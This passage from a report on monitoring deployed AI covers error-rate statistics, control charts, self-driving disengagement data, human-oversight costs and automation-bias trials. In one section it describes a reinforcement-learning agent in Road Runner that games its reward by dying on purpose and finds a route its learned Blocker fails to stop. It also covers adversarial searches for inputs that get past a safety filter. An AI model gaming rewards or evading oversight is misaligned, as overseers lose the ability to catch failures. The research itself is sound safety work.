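The bound also applies only to the mixture of cases in the sample. If the 250 outputs cover ten kinds of case equally, each kind has 25 reviews, and an error rate of 11% in any one of them could have gone unseen. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for monitoring individual patient groups for this reason, but notes that this is hard because correct answers to compare against are scarce. For very rare harms, the amount of data needed becomes impractical. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo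 and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that showing a difference in severe crashes between self-driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles.

### Control charts and the delay before an alarm

Detecting a change in the error rate is easier than proving that the rate is very low, because the operator compares the system with its own past. Factories have long used control charts for this, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use the same methods on medical AI. The operator plots f each week, draws a line above the usual level, and investigates when a point crosses it.

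The usual line is three standard deviations above the baseline. With a baseline f₀ and n reviews a week, it is at

f₀ + 3√(f₀(1 − f₀)/n).

For a baseline of 2% and 500 reviews a week, one standard deviation is 0.63 percentage points, so the warning line, three standard deviations above the baseline, is at about 3.9%. The rate crosses it when reviewers flag 20 or more outputs in a week, compared with the usual ten. If nothing has changed, that happens by chance about once in six years.

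If f rises to 3%, reviewers flag 15 outputs in an average week. That is below the alarm threshold of 20, which the count reaches by chance in only about one week in eight. Detection takes about two months on average, and more than three months in nearly one case in five. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a week and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the outputs they check, the rise means about 125 extra errors a week, or about 1,000 before the alarm. Reviewers miss nearly all of the extra errors because they see only one output in twenty.

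A sudden jump to 6% would almost certainly trigger the alarm in the first week. The chart is slow only for modest changes, and it gets slower with fewer reviews. With 100 reviews a week instead of 500, the alarm line rises to 6.2%, and the rise from 2% to 3% takes more than seven months to detect on average.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, shortens the delay by remembering earlier weeks. Instead of asking whether this week's count is extraordinary, it adds up small excesses. If x is the number of flags this week, the operator updates a running total C by the rule

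new C = max(0, old C + x − 12),

and investigates when C reaches 12. The 12 inside the rule lies between the ten flags expected normally and the 15 expected after the rise. In a normal week the total tends to fall back towards zero, whereas after the rise it gains about three a week. Counts of 14, 17, 13 and 18 bring it to 2, 7, 8 and then 14, which sounds the alarm in the fourth week although no single week came near 20.

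With these settings, the CUSUM detects the rise in under five weeks on average instead of eight, without extra reviews, and false alarms are about as rare as before. However, someone must decide in advance how large a change to look for, and a chart tuned to small changes can react slightly later to a large one.

### What a rise or a fall can mean

An alarm means only that f has changed. A rise may mean that the model has got worse, for instance after an update, or that the model is the same but new kinds of input have arrived. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services used a model with 48 inputs to predict which chronic patients were likely to need hospital care. The recorded values of one blood test, LDH, shifted over time, and the model could not detect that the same number now meant something different. Clalit found the shift by monitoring the inputs, without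 waiting for nurses to notice odd priorities.

The reviewers may also have become stricter, perhaps after new guidance or a publicised mistake. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, suggests checking how many radiologists in a department keep disagreeing with the AI. If they all do, the AI is probably at fault, but if only one does, the problem may lie with that reader. This check is useful, but it can't tell whether the model has got worse or the whole team has changed its standards.

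A fall is easier to misread, because it looks like good news. The model may have improved, but reviewers may instead be tired, or may have come to trust the system too much, as the experiments discussed later describe. In the example at the start of this section, f was 7% and the true error rate was 5.2%. If f drops to 5%, the true error rate may have halved to 2.6%, or it may have stayed at 5.2% while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to about 42%.

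### Telling the causes apart

Planting known errors among the outputs can separate the two explanations, provided reviewers don't know which outputs are planted. Reviewing 20 a week would take 4% of the time set aside for 500 reviews. After five weeks, reviewers should have flagged about 80 of the 100 planted errors if they are as careful as before, and about 42 if the fall in f came from inattention. Planting outputs already known to be correct measures the false-alarm rate in the same way.

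A hundred seeds are enough for the correction formula. If reviewers catch 80 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 71% and 87%, which in the earlier example puts p between 4.8% and 5.9%. More seriously, seeds measure the catch rate only for the kinds of mistakes someone thought to plant. Reviewers may catch every misplaced decimal and still miss a new kind of error. The operator also has to remove every seed before it takes effect, since a planted error left in a real patient's record can do the same harm as any other error.

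Double review estimates how many errors reviewers miss, without planting mistakes. Two reviewers check the same outputs without seeing each other's verdicts. Suppose one finds 40 genuine errors, the other finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 28 of the second's 35, or 80%, so the 40 errors on the first list are probably about 80% of the total, which would be about 50. Together the two found 47, so both missed about three.

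The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of error, their findings overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how large a shared blind spot can be, at least among machines. Eight configurations of one language model sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 of them, all eight gave the same answer and the human coders had given a different one. Human reviewers with the same training and guidelines may share errors too, so double review works best when the second reviewer has a different background.

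Rerunning old cases helps distinguish a change in the model from a change in its inputs. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If the current system does worse on them, the model has changed. If it does as well as before but f has risen, the new cases or the reviewers are more likely to be the cause. The table shows the expected pattern for each explanation.

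| What changed | Flagged-error rate | Errors on old reference cases | Seeded errors caught | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse model | rises | more | same | same |
| New kinds of input | rises | same | same | same |
| Stricter reviewers | rises | same | same or more | more |
| Better model | falls | fewer | same | same |
| Tired or over-trusting reviewers | falls | same | fewer | same or fewer |

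Real causes can overlap. New inputs, for example, can also make errors harder for reviewers to spot.

All of this requires a random sample, because the flagged-error rate among escalated cases depends on what gets escalated. In Yorke's experiment, the same rule (send an output to a person if its score is below 0.99) would have referred 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another, although their accuracy differed by at most about two points. An operator who changes a prompt could therefore fill the review queue with easy cases and see f fall sharply while the system makes as many mistakes as before. A random sample also covers the cases the system never escalates. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays a system clears as normal on its own, because otherwise no one would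 look at them again.

### Combining a few expert labels with many automated ones

Experts can't read every output. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Another AI system can check all the notes, but it also makes mistakes, so simply counting its verdicts gives a wrong error rate that looks precise. Prediction-powered inference uses the expert labels to correct the automated ones.

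Suppose a system has produced 10,000 outputs. Experts review a random 500 and mark 30 as wrong, or 6%. An automated checker marks 42 of the same 500, or 8.4%, so on this sample it overstates the error rate by 2.4 percentage points. On the other 9,500 outputs it marks 8%. Subtracting the overstatement gives an estimated error rate of 5.6%.

The general formula, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, includes a weight λ that controls how much to rely on the checker:

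estimate = λ × (checker's rate on the unlabelled outputs) + (experts' rate − λ × checker's rate on the labelled outputs).

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert labels, and with λ = 1 the formula gives the 5.6% above. For any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, even if the checker is badly biased, because the formula adds the checker's bias once and subtracts it once. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone.

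The choice of λ matters in the example. Suppose 24 of the checker's 42 marks match the experts'. The 500 expert labels alone give an estimate of 6.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points. With λ = 1, the margin barely shrinks, to 2.0 points. With λ = 0.53, the best value here, the estimate is 5.8% with a margin of 1.6 points, about as precise as an estimate from 840 expert labels alone.

When the unlabelled set is large, the fraction of expert labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the checker's verdicts and the experts'. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 80% of the labels, and a correlation of 0.5 saves 25%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that if the verdicts are unrelated, the method needs as many expert labels as it would without the checker.

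That makes the method weakest where expert time is most expensive. Take a checker that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, it saves about 63% of the expert labels. If 0.1% are wrong, most of its flags are false alarms, and it saves about 6%. The savings also depend on the kind of error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test in which eight designs of automated checker did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from one with a fact removed. To measure omissions, a hospital would therefore need almost as many clinicians' labels as it would without a checker.

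Experts must also choose their cases at random, or by known probabilities. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that if labels are missing for reasons connected with the answer, every method gives a biased result, including one that uses expert labels alone. An operator who labels only escalated cases has this problem. Song and colleagues also find that reusing the checker's training data makes margins of error too narrow. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to concentrate a fixed labeling budget without biasing the result. Their method collects expert labels more often where the automated predictions are uncertain, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

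Prediction-powered inference estimates what the experts would have said if they had reviewed every output. If the experts miss a fifth of the errors, the estimate leaves out a fifth too, so the operator still has to apply the correction formula.

### Clinicians' disagreement as a sign of drift

Hospitals already collect something close to a flagged-error rate when clinicians reject or override AI results. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to track these disagreements and to audit the AI against a reference standard, ideally the patient's final outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians check weekly or monthly for clusters of overrides and separate chance variation from drift. But according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered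 with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after launch.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 algorithms at the Mayo Clinic that together run more than 10,000 times a week on medical images. For four of them, radiologists press a button to accept the result, send it for rework or reject it, and the team plots the number of responses on a control chart. One week the count for an algorithm that measures body composition went far above the upper limit because a new user, who wanted a different algorithm's results, had been responding to the wrong ones. In two other cases an algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because images had stopped reaching it, once after someone changed the label on a type of scan. A chart of errors alone would not have shown either of these problems, because the algorithms were producing no results for radiologists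 to reject.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested disagreement monitoring more directly, using past chest X-rays at two NHS hospital trusts. Four readers at each site judged the output of commercial AI products in ten sessions of 18 X-rays each over three months. They accepted an output only if they agreed with every finding. At the first site the acceptance rate began at about 72% and stayed level. At the second, the fitted trend rose from about 70% to about 82%, a statistically significant change (P = 0.020).

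The vendors did not update their products during the study, and the X-rays were selected at random, so the fall in the rejection rate at the second site, from about 30% to 18%, probably came from the readers. Luis and colleagues point out that these readers were less experienced and fitted the task around clinical duties and on-call work, while those at the first site had dedicated sessions. They could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had stopped checking it properly, because the study had no correct answers to compare with and no seeded errors, which could have settled the question.

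The individual CUSUM charts were less sensitive than the combined analysis. One reader at the second site drifted towards the upper limit, but none of the eight readers crossed a limit in 180 cases, so a hospital relying on the charts alone would have seen no alarm.

The same study charted how often the AI reported each finding, which takes no reviewer time, and recorded drift in four findings. The researchers set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time and did not adjust for running many charts at once. With 20 such charts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%, so some of the four may be false alarms. They could analyse only the first site, because the platform had deleted the second site's raw data after 30 days. At least one researcher is affiliated with Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. The study shows that a hospital can run such monitoring, but it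 does not yet show that the monitoring prevents harm.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose a CUSUM for the automated checkers, based on how often clinicians disagree with them in random audits. The clinicians would judge without seeing the checker's verdict, and an alarm would be a reason to examine the system, the checker, its criteria and the mix of cases. Someone must also have the authority to act on an alarm. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework at Stanford Health Care that ties monitoring to specific actions when a system does not behave as intended.

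### California's disengagement reports

The longest public record of people stepping in to correct AI comes from self-driving cars. From 2014, California required companies testing such cars to report each "disengagement". The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition as a deactivation of the self-driving mode after the technology fails, or when safety requires the driver to take immediate control. Dividing miles driven by disengagements gives a figure that anyone can compare.

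Companies objected when people compared their disengagement rates. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise. Waymo still said the figure gave no relevant insight into its cars' abilities. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while others also drove in suburbs and on motorways, where drivers need to step in less often. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, said the measure created an "odd incentive" because a test driver who knows that every disengagement counts may hesitate to switch the system on in a difficult spot. A lawyer specialising in the field thought some of the objections were valid and others disingenuous, since the companies could have explained each disengagement more fully.

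The count also depends on the test driver's judgement, since some drivers take over early as a precaution and others wait. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites research in which disengagements by the cars became less frequent while those by drivers stayed high. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of trust. In the terms used here, f can stay high because a is high, even as p falls.

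The last annual figures invite the same comparison. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog set out the 2025 results for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure comes from only 20 events, so allowing for chance, its true rate could be anywhere from about one event every 39,000 miles to one every 99,000 miles. More importantly, the companies tested different cars in different places with different drivers. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also leave out driving under deployment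 permits, which includes Waymo's commercial service. Lin and colleagues use the reports to illustrate a wider mistake, treating data collected to monitor a system as if it came from a fair test between systems.

Comparing a company with its own past is more defensible. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025, with a three-sigma upper limit of about 103, but it had 244. Chance does not explain a rise that large, so something changed, although the totals can't show whether it was the software, the routes or the drivers' instructions. Because the reports are annual, the warning can also come up to a year late.

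The reports have now ended. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules, which take effect in stages according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must instead report system failures, vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, sudden hard braking during tests, crashes and total miles driven. All of these requirements except the one on braking also apply to commercial services. Companies will file some of the data monthly or quarterly. Hard braking is defined by physical measurements rather than a driver's opinion: a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

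The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. This should remove many false alarms, but it may also lower the catch rate. If a driver takes over because a car with no malfunction has misjudged a cyclist, the company may decide that the system did not fail and leave the takeover out of the data.

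## Simulations and benchmarks: how much human time a reliability target takes

Records such as California's show the results of one level of supervision at a time, so researchers can't use them to see how many more crashes there would have been in the same year with half as many interventions. In a simulation or on a benchmark, researchers can apply different review rules to the same cases and count the errors and human hours under each. But they have to decide beforehand what counts as an error and, in much of this work, how good the reviewer is.

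### "Trial without Error"

In reinforcement learning, a system (the "agent") learns from rewards which actions work well. It usually finds out that an action is disastrous by taking it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a human overseer could prevent every such mistake and then hand the job over to a machine.

The experiments used three Atari games and chose one event in each to stand in for a catastrophe. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. A person could see each of these coming and prevent it at the last moment, without any skill at the game.

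A human overseer watched a new agent play a slowed-down version of the game for about four and a half hours. Two of the researchers served as overseers. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer blocked it, a safe action replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained a classifier, the "Blocker", on which actions the overseer had and had not blocked. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers set it to block in doubtful cases, accepting false alarms to miss as few catastrophes as possible.

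Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one the researchers had taught to seek out the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophic actions without blocking them, but those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, this was because an agent that had mastered the game rarely met the forbidden zone, so further training gradually made it forget what it had learned about the zone. The probability it gave to a forbidden move kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched off further learning, the agent attempted forbidden moves much less often.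 A long clean record is therefore a weak reason to remove the check if an agent keeps learning after launch.

The *Road Runner* result came only after a failed attempt. An agent can score more points in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level than by going on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The scene looked unlike others in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't stop the agent. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

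The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting the overseers' wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell by 95%, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers had known something was wrong because the game counts deaths automatically. In most deployed systems, someone would have to keep reviewing a sample to notice such a problem.

### Why a safer system makes each failure more expensive to find

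The Blocker needed examples of catastrophic actions to learn from, and a person had to watch until the agent had attempted enough of them. Saunders and colleagues write the human time as

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In *Pong*, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds of the overseer's time, a little over four hours.

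The agent soon learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and after 200,000 frames it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Each example would have required 22 hours of watching instead of just over two minutes.

The number of observations per catastrophe is 1/p, so this is the cost per caught error from the first section, assuming reviewers catch every error, multiplied by the number of errors needed. An operator who only wants to prevent harm can review less as errors become rare, but one who wants to train or test an automatic checker needs roughly the same number of example errors however rare they become.

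Hard-to-reach dangers have the same effect. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing it would take a person at least a year, and concluded that their method would not scale even to other Atari games. They also noticed that a faster-learning agent can make oversight take longer, because it stops making the mistakes before the overseer has collected enough of them.

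### What later work reduced

One remedy is to keep failures frequent. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the same cost formula to simulated pucks, robot arms and four-legged walkers that had to avoid obstacles. They sometimes started the agent right beside the obstacle, and they hid the penalty for hitting it so that the agent would not learn to stay away too soon. Each judgement was simple enough to take about 0.1 seconds, and the human phase lasted about three hours for the easier tasks and five for the walkers. Keeping failures frequent works where a collision does no harm. A hospital cannot keep a system close to its worst mistakes so that reviewers have more to label, but it could use logs of past failures, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

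Better-chosen observations also help. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) let the agent plan with a learned model of its surroundings while the human was labelling. On a small grid with water to avoid, a blocker trained on 2,000 of these steps matched 100% of the human's decisions in a test, compared with 86% for one trained on steps from an ordinary agent. Both caught every unsafe action, so the improvement was fewer needless blocks. The test was also easier than supervising the agent during training. A blocker trained on 1,000 steps caught every unsafe action in the test, but the agent it supervised still ended up in the water 22 times during training.

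Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, had people judge imaginary failures. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena while keeping away from the edge. A neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action, and then generated videos of imaginary runs. One contractor at a time watched these videos and drew a curve rating each moment, which took ten hours in all. The resulting agent caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training than an ordinary one, and most of the remaining events were the contractors' own falls. Removing the recordings that contained falls made no significant difference to the finished agent's safety.

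With this method, the human time needed no longer depends on how rarely the agent fails. But 94% of the hours went into recording how one simple arena behaves, and the agent still collected only two of the three apples it was meant to find. A more varied workplace would presumably need far more recording.

People can also search for failures instead of waiting for them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a story-writing model that was supposed to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt. Contractors tried to write injuries that the filter would miss, and the researchers trained new versions of the filter on those examples. Finding a failure took an unaided contractor 20 minutes on average against the original filter and 44 minutes against the final one. With a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested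 replacements, the times were 13 and 26 minutes.

Finding each failure therefore took more human time here too, but the time only doubled, whereas in the *Pong* calculation it rises 600-fold. Deliberately searching for failures takes much less time than waiting for them to appear. On about 100,000 ordinary story snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final filters each missed two injuries. Someone reading at random would have to read about 50,000 snippets to find one miss, which would take 139 hours at ten seconds each. However, the failures people invent in a deliberate search may differ from those that ordinary use would produce, and Ziegler and colleagues did not eliminate either kind.

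### READY: choosing how much to review

An operator usually starts with a reliability target and wants to know how much human review it will take. *READY or Not*, by Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, which Scale AI published in September 2026, offers a procedure for working this out. Scale AI sells human labelling and review for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that these systems need it. However, the paper states its assumptions explicitly, and anyone can redo the calculation with different ones.

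The procedure needs a set of cases with known answers, and it works as follows.

1. The AI system handles every case alone and states how confident it is in each answer.
2. On half of the cases, the operator tries different confidence thresholds. Answers at or above the threshold go out without review, and a human handles the rest.
3. The operator picks the threshold that needs the least review while reaching the target plus a safety margin.
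4. The operator freezes that threshold and applies it to the other half of the cases.
5. The system "qualifies" only if the lower end of the estimate from this second half, at 95% confidence, still reaches the target.

The second half is necessary because a threshold chosen for doing well on certain cases will tend to look better on those cases than on new ones. For any threshold, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

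(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewer's success rate).

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits, 375 in each half. In one type of audit, the system must decide from a patient's record whether the kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the right baseline blood test and the time of the scan, apply the clinical standard and cite its evidence.

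GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Humans had to review 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 to qualify at a target of 76%, but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

Both figures look too high. A perfect reviewer who checked GPT-5.4's cases at random would have to see only about 12% of them to add the missing 3.2 points. But nobody reviewed the escalated cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of them would end up right. A review then improves accuracy on the average case by 17 points instead of 27, which raises the share needed to about 19%. With the five-point safety margin, the threshold has to reach 81% accuracy on the first half of the cases, and random review would have to cover about 48%. Sending the least confident answers to review lowers the share to 39.2%.

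| Share of cases a human must review | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer, random cases, 76% | 12% | 13% |
| 90% reviewer, random cases, 76% | 19% | 20% |
| 90% reviewer, random cases, 81% | 48% | 49% |
| 90% reviewer, least confident cases, 81% (the study's result) | 39.2% | 29.6% |

Most of the extra review comes from the margin, which allows for uncertainty about how well the system performs. Across all the targets the researchers tried, only 46% of the chosen thresholds qualified without the margin, compared with 95% with it. In hindsight, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had more margin than they needed, with lower bounds of 79.7% and 82.6%. GLM-5.2 had too little, since its threshold scored 76.2% on the second half but had a lower bound of 72.5%. That threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review, so few that even a perfect reviewer could not have closed the gap.

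A larger set of cases with known answers would justify a smaller margin. Experts label those cases only once, whereas a high review share takes up their time for as long as the system runs. For a busy service, labelling a few thousand more cases could easily save more expert time than it takes.

A target of 76% is also modest for clinical work. The published figures imply that about 78% of GPT-5.4's unreviewed answers and 84% of Sonnet 5's were right. The target applies to the average over all cases, which the reviewed cases raise because they are assumed to be 90% accurate.

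The share of cases that need review rises quickly with the target. At a target of 85%, all 16 systems needed review of more than 90% of their cases. This follows almost entirely from the assumptions rather than from the systems' performance. Reviewers are assumed to succeed 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise the overall success rate above 90%. The target plus the margin is exactly 90%, which leaves hardly any room for unreviewed answers that are less accurate than the reviewer's.

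Chatrath and colleagues also repeated the analysis with better and worse reviewers. Averaged over all systems and targets, the review share was 39% with perfect reviewers, 53% with reviewers who succeed 90% of the time and 76% with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time. Less capable reviewers must review more cases because each review achieves less. The definition of success affected the share about as much. When they also counted right answers reached by a seriously faulty process as failures, the average share rose from 53% to 70%.

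### How well stated confidence picks out errors

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 differ because of how well each system's confidence tracks its mistakes. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet 5 had given the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Across all 16 systems, this figure ranged from 56% to 71% and was almost unrelated to accuracy. An operator therefore cannot assume that the system with the best benchmark score will need the least review.

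These signals are weak. Even in the half of cases where Sonnet 5 was most confident, it was wrong about one time in six. Some systems also stated their confidence too coarsely to be useful. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different values, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so it qualified at 76% only by sending every case to a human.

The systems' stated confidence also varied much less than their accuracy. Their plain "yes" answers were right 86% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 89%. When they called a case medically ambiguous, they were right only 34% of the time, but their average stated confidence was still 80%.

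Chatrath and colleagues compared their threshold with a cruder rule that sends every "indeterminate" answer to a human, whatever the stated confidence, and applies a threshold only to the rest. The cruder rule needed slightly less review on average (49% of cases against 53%), although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. They caution that it works only because indeterminate answers are unreliable in these data, and that the rule provides no way to detect a change in that. Still, an operator who knows which kinds of answer tend to be wrong can combine that knowledge with the system's stated confidence, which doesn't capture it.

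### From single steps to whole cases

A clinical audit ends in one answer that a human can check once, but many agents carry out a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, March 2026) studies this problem using the purchasing records of a multinational company. The records cover 251,734 purchases, from the order or request to the payment of the invoice, and contain about 1.6 million events.

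Their simulated agent looks up what the company's staff and software most often did next in the same situation and does that. It passes the step to a human if the records contain fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if a lot of money is typically at stake, or if past practice varied too much. They measure this variation as entropy, which is one bit when two next steps are equally likely and two bits when four are.

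With the limit at two bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of purchases were completed without a human. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the agent still took 53.3% of steps alone, but only 7.1% of purchases were completed without a human. A company whose agent handles most steps alone may therefore still need a person involved in nearly every purchase.

Pal and Bhattacharya express the cost of a case in an equation. With L for the loss per error, as before, it amounts to

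cost per case = c_A × T + (c_H − c_A) × H + L × E.

Here T is the number of steps in the case, H is the number of steps that go to a human, and E is the number of errors the agent makes on the steps it takes alone. An automatic step costs c_A and a step sent to a human costs c_H. A stricter limit raises H and lowers E.

To test the rule, they built the agent from the earliest 80% of purchases and ran it on the latest 20%. The table gives the results for three limits. A purchase counts as correct if every step the agent took alone matched what happened next.

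| Entropy limit | Steps per purchase that go to a human | Purchases completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |

More human time yields more correct purchases, but with diminishing returns. Going from the loosest limit to the middle one takes about eight extra human steps per additional correct purchase, and going from the middle one to the strictest takes nearly 13.

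The equation shows when the strictest limit is worth its cost. Suppose an automatic step costs 10 cents and a human one $5. Compared with the middle limit, the strictest adds 0.76 human steps per purchase, which cost an extra $3.72, and prevents about 0.39 errors. The strictest limit therefore saves money if an error costs the company more than about $9.50. This threshold is low because the agent gets more than a third of its own steps wrong at the middle limit, so about half of the extra human steps prevent an error.

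### What simulated reviewers leave out

Pal and Bhattacharya count every step that goes to a human as correct. If people got 95% of those steps right, and the steps were spread evenly over the purchases, the strictest limit would give about 48% correct purchases instead of 55.6%, and the loosest about 41% instead of 45.2%. The benefit of the extra human time would shrink from ten points to less than seven. It is also uncertain which of the agent's steps were wrong, because a step that differs from the records may have been just as good.

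The reviewer in READY makes mistakes at a fixed rate. In practice, a system's least confident cases are probably harder than average for people too, and may take longer to review. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer's success can depend on which cases get escalated. A fixed rate also doesn't account for fatigue or automation bias, and it is the same whether the reviewer works from scratch or reads the system's answer first.

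*Trial without Error* used real human overseers, the researchers themselves. Their task was easier than a specialist's review of a long patient record, because they knew exactly what to look for and watched a slowed-down game in which the danger was obvious. They still mislabelled enough frames to matter.

Novel situations are mostly missing as well. READY splits one pool of cases at random, so both halves contain the same kinds of case, and its guarantee covers only that mixture. Pal and Bhattacharya's split by date is a more demanding test. The agent's accuracy on the later purchases differed from the prediction by an average of 3.4 points, and it was lower than predicted at all three limits in the table. A change in the company's purchasing rules could have made the difference much larger.

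READY reports the lowest reviewer success rate at which each chosen threshold would still qualify, so operators can check at least this assumption. For the 76% target, the lowest rate was 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. If clinicians resolved just 75% of the escalated audits correctly, only Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify. A hospital could measure its clinicians' rate by mixing cases with known answers into the escalated ones.

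## Controlled experiments: how many errors reviewers catch

Most of the worked examples so far have used a catch rate, s, of 80%. Researchers have measured catch rates by planting errors, and in several of the experiments described here, people found fewer than half of the errors.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted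 the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three assessors who didn't know which advice a physician had received graded the reasoning. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

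These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. That figure may include physicians who got the case right without opening the recommendation, so it is not exactly a catch rate. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline. According to the summary in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

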